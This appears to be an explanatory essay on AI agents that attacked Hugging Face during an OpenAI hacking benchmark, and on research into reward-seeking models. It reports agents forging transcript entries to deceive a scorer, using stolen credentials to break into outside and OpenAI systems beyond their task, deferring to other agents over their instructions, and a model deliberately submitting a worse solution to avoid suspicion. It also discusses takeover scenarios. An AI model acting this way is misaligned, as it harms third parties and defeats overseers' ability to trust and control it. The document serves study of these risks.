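On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of IM1 and other models derived from it, and moved the weights into restricted storage. This meant OpenAI didn't have to rely on penalties, which might not have removed the model's habits, but it also means the incident provides no evidence about whether penalties would have worked.

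OpenAI slowed its work on other models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it tried smaller ones and looked for stronger evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview for Heath's *Will Anthropic slow down?* (2026) that the company was studying "various degrees of misalignment".

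A pause alone doesn't reverse updates that training has already made. OpenAI used the pause to make its training environments more secure and to extend its monitoring, which now covers all reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitors. If monitors detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Catching a break-in early could keep it from earning a reward. Monitoring every run also leaves fewer unwatched situations that a model could learn to recognise.

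OpenAI is also making wider use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it succeeded, and that reward agents for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If an honest report earned full reward, breaking in would earn no more, so training would not favour it. But a grader that can't tell impossible tasks from hard ones will also reward models for giving up on the hard ones.

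Anthropic also slowed some of its training. After three incidents that it disclosed in July, the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks on models it had not yet released, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Most of this training had resumed by the time Anthropic announced the pause. The company told Axios, in a 2026 article of the same title, that it wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies identified their reinforcement-learning environments as a source of the problem.

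On November 30, Anthropic announced a longer delay, this time to pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would not begin pre-training its next model until at least January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). He said that Anthropic would use the time, at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Pre-training does not reward a model for completing tasks, so delaying it does not in itself change which behaviour reinforcement learning will later strengthen.

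## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test. Most of them ran on IM1, the research model that OpenAI had trained while agents were exploiting flaws in the company's systems. Because this was a test rather than training, their scores did not change the model's weights.

OpenAI published a detailed account of the attack on August 26. Wijk and colleagues published another the same day for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Cotra was one of the three investigators, so she helped examine the incident that best tests her 2022 prediction.

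### ExploitGym and its impossible tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model exploits flaws in software. Each task gives the agent a target program on a separate machine and names one vulnerability in it. The agent has to use that vulnerability to retrieve a flag, a piece of data hidden in the target, and submit it as proof. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions told agents to use only the named vulnerability and warned that they would fail if they did anything else.

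Many of the tasks have no solution. A flaw can be real but too limited to let anyone reach the flag, and task writers can't always tell in advance. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI found that its models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). That figure may be lower than the developers' estimate because a model can sometimes get the right flag by a forbidden route.

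Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the attack. This fits the earlier illustration of incentives, in which an agent that can't succeed honestly has the most to gain from cheating. OpenAI also says that the agents rarely gave up, and that those behind the incident used extremely large amounts of reasoning. Some had budgets that let them run for days.

### From a request for help to an attack

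OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7, after making repairs earlier that month. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox meant to isolate it from the others. But they all fetched software packages from Artifactory, the service that agents had used as a message board during training. Stuck agents searched it for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents' activity.

Late on July 8, an agent with an impossible task used Artifactory to post a request for help. More than 50 agents joined it within a few hours. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

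Within an hour, one agent proposed a general way to cheat by deriving the flag for any task without solving it. In Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra says another agent, which had solved its own task properly, confirmed within four hours that the derived flags were correct. From then on, any agent that knew the method could have submitted the derived flag for its task and received full marks.

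The agents had read the ExploitGym paper, and they kept working because they mistakenly believed that a scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had used the named vulnerability. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Agents that had already seen their derived flags described themselves as "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find the flag in their transcripts and fail them, even if they later seemed to solve the task properly.

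The agents therefore spent the next few days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. One agent had the same impossible task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. It took over the founder's notes and gave other agents hundreds of assignments. Some of these agents worked on falsifying transcripts, while others studied the scorer or built altered versions of the target programs that an agent could solve in the intended way. Progress often depended on agents that volunteered for experiments likely to end their runs.

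The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On July 10 an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. Early the next day the same agent got a Hugging Face server to release private files, and by the late afternoon another agent could run its own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part at some point. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined.

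OpenAI reports that agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Scientific American described the damage the companies had disclosed by late July as limited.

The attack was fading before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19. By then, agents had spent most of a week breaking further into OpenAI's own network, and they gained full administrator access to a research cluster that day. OpenAI traced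 the Hugging Face intrusion to its agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

### Why the agents wanted to get into Hugging Face

The agents hoped to find records at Hugging Face of other attempts at ExploitGym, or of how the scorer worked. Some thought that parts of the scorer, or the target programs, might run on the company's servers, though Hugging Face played no part in scoring the test.

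Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their motives. An agent could have several.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, its code or direct access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
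| Exploring for anything useful | 44 |
| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

When the model had to assign each agent one main motive, it labeled about 60% as trying to understand or reach the scorer and about 30% as trying to find solutions or other attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. They also warn that the two motives are hard to separate, since an agent might seek another agent's transcript to see how the scorer had judged it.

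OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, and calls attempts to look up answers online a primary driver of the incident. The difference matters for Cotra's prediction because an agent that studies the scorer in order to deceive it is preparing to bypass the official channel for getting a score. An agent that submits a stolen answer still uses that channel, as did the agent that opened a protected answer key.

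The explanation Wijk and colleagues favour fits the agents' situation better. By July 11 the board had been able to derive flags for more than two days, and many agents were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. They lacked a way to make a flag look legitimate. Still, many agents had no clear plan. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers wrote that even the logs of failed attempts might contain something new.

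### The three routes Cotra predicted

Cotra's 2022 appendix described three ways Alex might bypass the official channels for reward. The agents tried something close to two of them.

| Route in the 2022 appendix | What agents tried in July 2026 | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the logs that evaluators read | Falsify new entries in their transcripts, and rewrite or delete earlier ones | False entries in about 7% of transcripts, all small tests. No successful rewriting of earlier entries |
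| Interfere with the software that evaluators use to enter scores | Study and tamper with the scorer, and replace the target programs | Some information about the scorer. No successful tampering by July 13 |
| Bribe an employee to change the rewards | No reported bribery. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset | Another agent vetoed the email |

The false entries are the closest match to the prediction. An affected transcript showed one command when the computer had run another. At least a dozen agents helped develop ways of doing this, and nearly a hundred tried them. By the end of July 9, at least 30 had altered the output in their transcripts, and two days later the agents could replace a recorded command completely. These changes appeared in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues were reading.

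Cotra had imagined a model editing its logs to look better to human evaluators. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that wrote about altering transcripts always said the purpose was to deceive the automated scorer. But a person might also rely on the records containing the false entries, and the same technique would work on both the scorer and a person. The false entries deceived nobody in this test, because OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts and its monitors of written reasoning were not running.

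At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false entries. This is probably an undercount, because the search missed some known cases, including one by the founder of the board, and more skilful forgeries would be harder to find. At least 20% of the agents wrote that they were interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier, looser searches, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, found a share of around 50%.

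Some evidence also suggests that the agents did not get much further than this. Setting up a false entry left visible signs earlier in the transcript. The agents also made no apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning, so they often wrote that they were going to forge an entry before they did it. If agents had got as far as hiding large parts of their work, Wijk and colleagues would expect to have seen some moderately ambitious forgeries, and they saw none.

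Falsifying new entries could not help an agent that was already poisoned, because the record of its derived flag already existed. Wijk and colleagues note that such an agent would have had to change its past records or tamper with the scoring process. Many tried to change the records by editing or deleting copies of logs inside their own sandboxes, though they usually recognised that a scorer would rely on a copy they couldn't reach. The investigators found no attempt that had succeeded by July 13, but they can't rule out a later success, since agents gained much more access to OpenAI's systems over the following week.

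Tampering with the scorer was harder still, because the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and finished. Some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after their own runs ended. Other agents learned from this the beginning of the command that started the scorer, but the investigators saw no agent change a score.

Replacing a target program doesn't quite match any of Cotra's examples. It gives the agent an easier task than the one its score is supposed to measure, without changing the scorer or the log. The agents built solvable versions of many targets and stored them in Artifactory, but the investigators never saw the test use one. Later agents may have succeeded. *Ajeya Cotra* describes OpenAI's technical report as showing that agents running on a different model found the old board on July 19, continued this work, and loaded the altered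 targets. Cotra's own investigation did not cover that date.

The agents were more cautious about approaching people. One agent found an email account's login on a machine the agents had taken over, and considered sending a polite request to the researcher who controlled a private dataset. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. The agent that objected had found the Hugging Face credentials and first extracted files from the company's servers.

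Several agents also asked for access to private datasets through Hugging Face itself, and a few got it. One chose to send its request from a stolen account because that account looked better established. Another submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project with a description that made it look harmless.

None of this resembles bribing an employee for a better score. But the agents had little opportunity to do that, since the test was automated and gave them nobody to talk to. The absence of bribery is therefore weak evidence about what a model like Alex would do if it worked with people who could change its rewards.

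### Agents that objected, and agents that considered telling a human

The agents often recognised that nobody had authorised what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for this and found no agent that had concluded attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One agent admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

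A few agents refused to take part, including one quoted by OpenAI that read about the break-in on the board and called it "clearly unethical". Some agents took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data. One agent that objected only in part had the means to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but it kept using stolen credentials. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely made a material difference to what the agents did.

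A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none of them did so. Some wrote that reporting was not part of their task. Others saw no way to reach anyone, but did not look for one. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were a suitable authority. One agent saw a private key in some logs and posted a call for urgent containment there.

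In 2022 Cotra suggested that developers might have several different models monitor one another. The attack is not a fair test of that proposal, because nobody had asked these agents to monitor anything and about 95% of them ran on the same model. But it does suggest that developers shouldn't expect agents to report misconduct they happen to see.

The agents put much less effort into hiding from people than into getting past automated security checks. They frequently wrote about how to get past these checks, at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, usually because a check was blocking their next step. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents reasoned about how to avoid being noticed by humans. This differs from Cotra's scenario, in which Alex understands the psychology of its evaluators and plans around it.

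### How much the other agents mattered

One of Cotra's two reasons for expecting few break-ins was that good opportunities might be scarce. Scarcity offers less protection when agents share what they find. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of finding an opening. If they work in isolation, on average about one agent finds an opening and the rest gain nothing. If they tell each other what they find, there is a 70% chance that all 1,200 will have an opening to use.

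In July, one agent derived the flags, one found the credentials and another gained control of a server, and hundreds of others could build on each result. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. The group was also inefficient. Agents duplicated each other's work, ignored requests to pause, and once sent out a false prediction about system resets that persuaded others to rush their experiments.

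Other agents affected an agent's willingness to act, as well as its ability. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its task did not cover real outside infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. OpenAI concludes that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

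The transcripts can't show how the same agents would have behaved alone. Most had found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so they were not typical of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Researchers would need to give similar agents the same tasks with and without the board to separate the influence of other agents from this selection effect.

Some agents went further and risked their own runs for the group. Other agents urged one with a very large remaining budget to sacrifice itself, and it agreed to end its run early so that they could learn about the scorer. It was already poisoned and wrote that its prospects were perhaps near zero. It therefore had almost nothing to lose, so its choice needn't reflect concern for the others. The agent that had invented this kind of experiment backed out of its own because it still expected to pass and thought the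 risk was too high.

Agents also regularly shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and the investigators did not notice any agents using the group's work without contributing. This may be partly because OpenAI trains some agents to cooperate. In 2022, Cotra mostly described one model pursuing its own score. An agent that gives up its score for the group doesn't fit that description well, which is one reason people disagree about whether these agents were seeking reward at all.

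### Whether the agents only did what the test asked

Some security experts, including Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, thought the agents had simply done what people asked. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, and had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work because they would have interfered with the test. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, told Scientific American that this kind of testing was "totally normal" and that what had changed was the models' capability.

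The agents' instructions named one program and one vulnerability and ruled out every other approach, so they don't support the claim that the agents merely obeyed. The agents understood the restriction well enough to spend days trying to make it look as if they had complied. They would have had no reason to fake the permitted method if they had believed they were free to use any other.

The missing safeguards explain more about why the attack succeeded than why the agents attempted it. Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But turning off a classifier doesn't give a model a reason to attack another company. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not trained IM1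 to comply with every request or built it to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

The objection has some force. A hacking test makes breaking into computers seem like ordinary work, so only the target and method distinguish what is permitted from what is forbidden. OpenAI's later finding that its usual instructions and software for ChatGPT could reduce such behaviour more than a hundredfold also suggests that the setting mattered a great deal. The attack is good evidence of how persistent agents behave in a loosely guarded hacking test, but much weaker evidence of how the same model behaves when answering customers' questions.

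Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, considers the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem. The two are hard to separate in Cotra's prediction, because she expected break-ins where a model had a reason to attempt one and the company had left an opening. She recommended better security for the same reason. Isolating the agents properly would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not have removed their interest in deceiving the scorer.

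### Limits of the investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes), so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

Sol was an awkward choice for this work, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. They also caught factual errors, some only after a long time, and they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately. Counts that depend on Sol's judgement, such as the 97 agents interested in the scorer, are therefore approximate. The evidence is firmer where the investigators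 could read a message or a false entry directly.

The roughly 285 transcripts the investigators had on their second visit covered only about 30% of the communication about the attack, while the final set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. They discovered the false entries only on the third visit. If the investigation had ended in early August, it would have missed the evidence most directly relevant to Cotra's prediction.

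OpenAI also limited the investigation. The investigators could not run IM1, and their agreement covered only June 26 to July 13. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They accepted no payment, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about the text.

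The incident is limited as evidence for Cotra's prediction mainly because ExploitGym was an evaluation. Its scores weren't used to update the models, so the agents had no reward to gain in Cotra's sense, and the incident can't show whether training would have made successful deception more common. It does show that a trained model will put enormous effort into deceiving a scorer. That effort achieved nothing, since the flags the agents had derived on the first night would have passed.

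### Cotra's reaction

Cotra wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had misunderstood the incident before investigating it. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had created several helpers, and that they had gone to Hugging Face to steal answers. She was surprised by how many agents there were, how much they communicated, their focus on the scorer, their willingness to take risks for one another, and their efforts to manipulate logs.

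She compared the attack with the typical reward hacks of six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test or open a forbidden file, and felt that it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the takeover scenario she had in mind, agents set up a lasting, unauthorised operation inside an AI company, bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect them, while the company hands over more and more of its work to AI. She thought frontier agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. She also worried that the attack might be the last clear warning, because future agents could hide their activity much better if they tried to deceive people as well as an automated scorer.

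Platformer reported that her essay helped revive a debate about whether lawmakers should move faster to slow frontier model development. It also quoted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who joked that if the same events had been fiction, readers would have rejected them as "too on the nose". OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

Others thought the language made the agents sound too human. Haldar criticises Patel's written account for describing them as "giddy with excitement" and as having "sacrificed themselves", and would prefer something closer to an air-accident report. This is a fair complaint about the volunteers, whose choices may have had a more ordinary explanation. It applies less to the false entries or the stolen credentials, which are on record however people describe them.

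Some of Cotra's readers doubted her larger conclusion. One asked how a takeover could happen so soon. Cotra later clarified that she expected agents to be able to establish a hidden operation within six months, and did not mean that they would have taken over by then. Another reader suggested a simpler description, in which a system tries very hard to finish its task and communicates or hides information because that helps.

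Her figure of 50% is difficult to assess because there is no agreed way to measure how far cheating on a test is from taking over a company. The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, and investigators found no plan beyond that. The agents misread the scoring, and the attack largely stalled when its coordinators stopped running. But the work did not depend entirely on any one agent. The founder of the board passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget, and the agents that found the board on July 19 could resume the project a week after its leaders had stopped.

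## Whether the models were after reward or after the task

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no reward to gain, and some gave up their own chance of passing in order to help other agents. Their behavior fits poorly with the simplest version of Cotra's prediction, in which a model pursues reward and breaks into systems to get it. People have questioned that version since the month she published the prediction.

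### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, under the name TurnTrout, had asked Cotra why training would make a model value reward at all. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives Turner's own answer, which is that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led up to it. In this account, a model doesn't have to pursue reward, or even know that it exists, for reward to have this effect.

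Turner's example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as the thought that the shop is nearby or that the friends are good company. If none of those thoughts was about reward, the meal won't make the person more interested in reward. But if the person went in thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, they would become slightly more of a reward-seeker.

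Turner also imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Eventually the robot understands what the button does and could press it itself. But its training has strengthened thoughts about rubbish, and pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish therefore has a reason not to press the button.

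Turner argues that training can select for models that get a lot of reward without producing models that want it, just as evolution selected for passing on genes without producing animals whose goal is to pass on genes. Suppose an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects equally strongly for getting reward, reaching the goal, and reaching red objects.

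Turner's proposed test for a "reward optimizer" is whether it reliably chooses reward when it can either get reward or complete the task, but not both. Turner expected intelligent agents to care somewhat about reward, but less than about the things they had been rewarded for doing.

The argument applies to policy-gradient training, and Turner noted that starting from a pretrained language model might change the picture in ways the essay didn't analyse. This gap is important because the robot knows nothing about reward when its training begins, whereas a language model has already read a great deal about it. If, in even a few early attempts, a model thinks about how it will be scored, and those attempts do better than the rest, training can strengthen that way of thinking, as it did for the second pizza eater. Turner's objection is therefore strong against the idea that reinforcement learning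 automatically produces reward-seeking, but weaker against the idea that a language model could develop it.

### Agents that treat reward as evidence

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reached a much more alarming conclusion a month later in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Their agent plans its actions in an unfamiliar environment and has to work out its goal from the rewards it receives.

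Suppose people send an agent a large reward because they like something about the state of the world. The agent could conclude that its goal is to bring about that state, or that its goal is to have the reward sent. Both explanations fit everything it has seen, and no observation can refute the second. This gives the agent an incentive to take control of how its reward is provided. A similar problem arises in the mirror worlds that Everitt, Hutter and others described in 2017, where an agent could not tell true rewards from corrupt ones.

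The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at coming up with hypotheses about its environment, understands the value of testing them, and acts rationally on that understanding. It also assumes that the agent doesn't start with a strong bias towards the goal its designers intended, and that it can test which of the two explanations is right without giving up much. Finally, Cohen and colleagues assume that an agent with enough ways of acting can probably achieve anything that theory doesn't rule out, and that an advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents who try to stop it.

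In the University of Oxford's summary of the work, Cohen asks whether researchers could design advanced agents that avoid these assumptions. Today's language models may already avoid some of them. Cohen's agent uses its past rewards as evidence of what to pursue, but a policy-gradient program uses rewards to change the model's weights and doesn't show them to the model as evidence. This method doesn't require the model to infer whether its goal is the reward itself. A model that plans and detects that it is being scored may still try to infer what the scorer wants, though, and researchers can test for that.

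### What remains of the four claims

Cotra's argument doesn't depend on Turner being wrong. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, she wrote that seizing control would be Alex's best strategy whatever its motives. If it wanted reward, it could keep its rewards high indefinitely, and if it wanted something else, it would gain the freedom, security and resources to pursue that.

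If Turner is right, Cotra could still be correct that the reward process has exploitable vulnerabilities, since that claim is about computers and procedures. She could also still be correct that success reinforces itself, because Turner's whole account depends on the same mechanism. Turner accepts that an agent that happens to press the reward button early in training becomes more likely to press it again. Turner therefore recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand the consequences, which has much the same purpose as Cotra's advice on security.

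If a model is after the task rather than the reward, the claim that it may find breaking in worthwhile applies to fewer cases. A model that only cares about repairing software has no reason to raise its recorded reward for its own sake, but it might break into a server to get a file it needs. It might even interfere with its reward for other reasons. In a note to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope says that the agent would probably want control over the reward button to prevent training from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse.

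Cotra's claim that penalties may not remove the motive still partly holds. Kutasov and colleagues found that what a model learns in one setting often fails to carry over to others, which can happen whatever the model's motive. But Cotra also expected penalties to teach Alex to pursue its final recorded reward, which requires Alex to keep track of how people will score it. If Turner is right, models are less likely to forge logs or alter ratings, but about as likely as before to break into systems when doing so helps them finish their work.

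### Three motives that look alike

A model that breaks into a system during a test might want the reward, a passing score or the completed task. Here, "want" refers to how the model's behaviour would change if its circumstances changed. In ordinary training, all three motives lead to the same behaviour, because repairing the software passes the tests and passing the tests earns the reward.

To tell the motives apart, researchers have to break the links between the task, the score and the reward. They could give the model a faulty scorer that rejects a correct repair and accepts a wrong one. They could convince it that nobody will train on the score. Or they could let it raise the stored reward while the scorer's verdict remains a fail. The table shows how a model with each motive would be expected to act.

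| Motive | The scorer rejects the correct repair and accepts a wrong one | Nobody will train on the score | The model can raise its stored reward, but the verdict remains a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting the reward | Submits the wrong repair | Loses interest in passing | Raises the reward |
| Wanting a passing score | Submits the wrong repair | Still tries to pass | Leaves the reward alone |
| Wanting the task done | Submits the correct repair | Still repairs the software | Leaves the reward alone |

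Only a model aiming for reward would raise a stored number attached to a failed attempt. A model aiming for a passing score would submit a repair it knew was wrong, and would still try to pass when the score had no effect on training. A model aiming to complete the task would submit the correct repair even though it expected to fail.

Real models are unlikely to fit the table neatly. A model that spent its whole training trying to pass tests may keep trying out of habit when it isn't being trained, even if it originally learned to pass them because passing earned reward. Models can also have several motives at once. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that would all do very well in training. It says that the boundaries between these motives are blurry and that there is no particular reason to expect reward-seeking over the others. Redwood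 Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current models' misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly similar to what this family of motives would produce.

In one incident described in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers but deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that only wanted the task done would have had no reason to make its answer worse. Wanting a score that would stand up to scrutiny explains this better, though the incident doesn't show whether the model cared about the score itself or the reward that might follow.

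### An experiment on whom the model tries to please

The incident appears in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The study tested whether a model follows its grader (the paper's word for the scorer) when the grader's preferences conflict with those of users or developers.

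The researchers could not just tell a model what the grader wanted, because capable models often recognise this as a test. In one transcript, the model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of fictional documents about what different parties preferred. A language model wrote these documents, which included news articles, company memos and academic papers. None of them described how AI models behaved, so the model could not learn the behaviour by imitation.

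For each comparison, they trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions of the facts. In one version, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate of double quotes when leadership prefers them

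A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader. The researchers converted the rates to log-odds before subtracting, so that a change would still show up in habits that were already very common or very rare.

Giving the grader and the users opposing preferences solves a problem that undermined earlier versions of the experiment. If the documents described only the grader's preference, a model that wanted to please users might reasonably conclude that users shared it, and would then write code the way the grader liked without caring about the grader.

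Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version to cover three coding-style choices and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew between the early and late versions. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

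In a test of honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded task completion and a leadership that wanted honesty, and the other set swapped the two preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
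|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promise at nearly the 87% rate before it read the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion barely changed its behaviour. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it far more honest. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that the model valued keeping its word. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, where a model was under pressure to falsify reports to regulators.

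Højmark and colleagues also checked whether their method could detect a motive they already knew about. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or leadership. The method mostly identified whom each copy had learned to please, though the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. On one matter of coding style, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

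This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but it doesn't show that the model wants reward in Turner's sense. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly, as basing behaviour on beliefs about what a grader rewards, and they count a test's scorer or a monitor watching a finished model as a grader. Their experiment can distinguish pleasing the grader from pleasing users or developers, but it can't distinguish wanting a passing score from wanting the reward. It also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal.

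The results also varied between tasks. The increase was clear on short programming problems and in the promise test, but smaller and less certain on two other main evaluations. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course and tested a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against assuming that any amount of such training produces reward-seeking.

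According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic also found signs inside Claude Opus 4.8 that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so at least in that case the model was using that representation to earn reward.

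### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In 2022 Turner noted that training on a broad range of tasks might encourage reward-seeking. Thinking about reward could help a model both solve mazes and write sonnets, whereas skill at either task helps only with that task. Researchers have since begun to study this mathematically.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common in a model. They tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that spreading the same amount of computing over more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking.

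A simplified illustration shows why. Under the policy-gradient update described earlier, a rare behaviour spreads slowly at first. While it remains rare, the number of attempts before it takes off is roughly:

1 / (step size × reward advantage × starting probability)

Suppose every environment has its own trick for scoring well, which the model initially tries in one attempt out of 100. The model can also work out what the scorer rewards, a general strategy that it initially tries in one attempt out of 10,000. Both earn one more point of reward than ordinary work, and the step size is 0.01. The model then needs about 10,000 attempts in an environment to learn that environment's trick. It needs about a million attempts to learn the general strategy, but they can come from any environment.

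| Number of environments | Total attempts before the separate tricks take off | Total attempts before the general strategy takes off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With a budget of two million attempts, a developer who used 10 environments would get a model with 10 separate tricks. A developer who spread the same budget over 1,000 environments would get a model that thinks about its scorer. The general strategy wins the race when:

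number of environments > starting probability of a trick / starting probability of the general strategy

If the general strategy started out ten times rarer, the developer would need ten times as many environments for it to become dominant. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay on LessWrong, found a similar relationship in a toy model. Enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant however rare it was at the start, and the boundary where it became dominant was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of variety against initial rarity.

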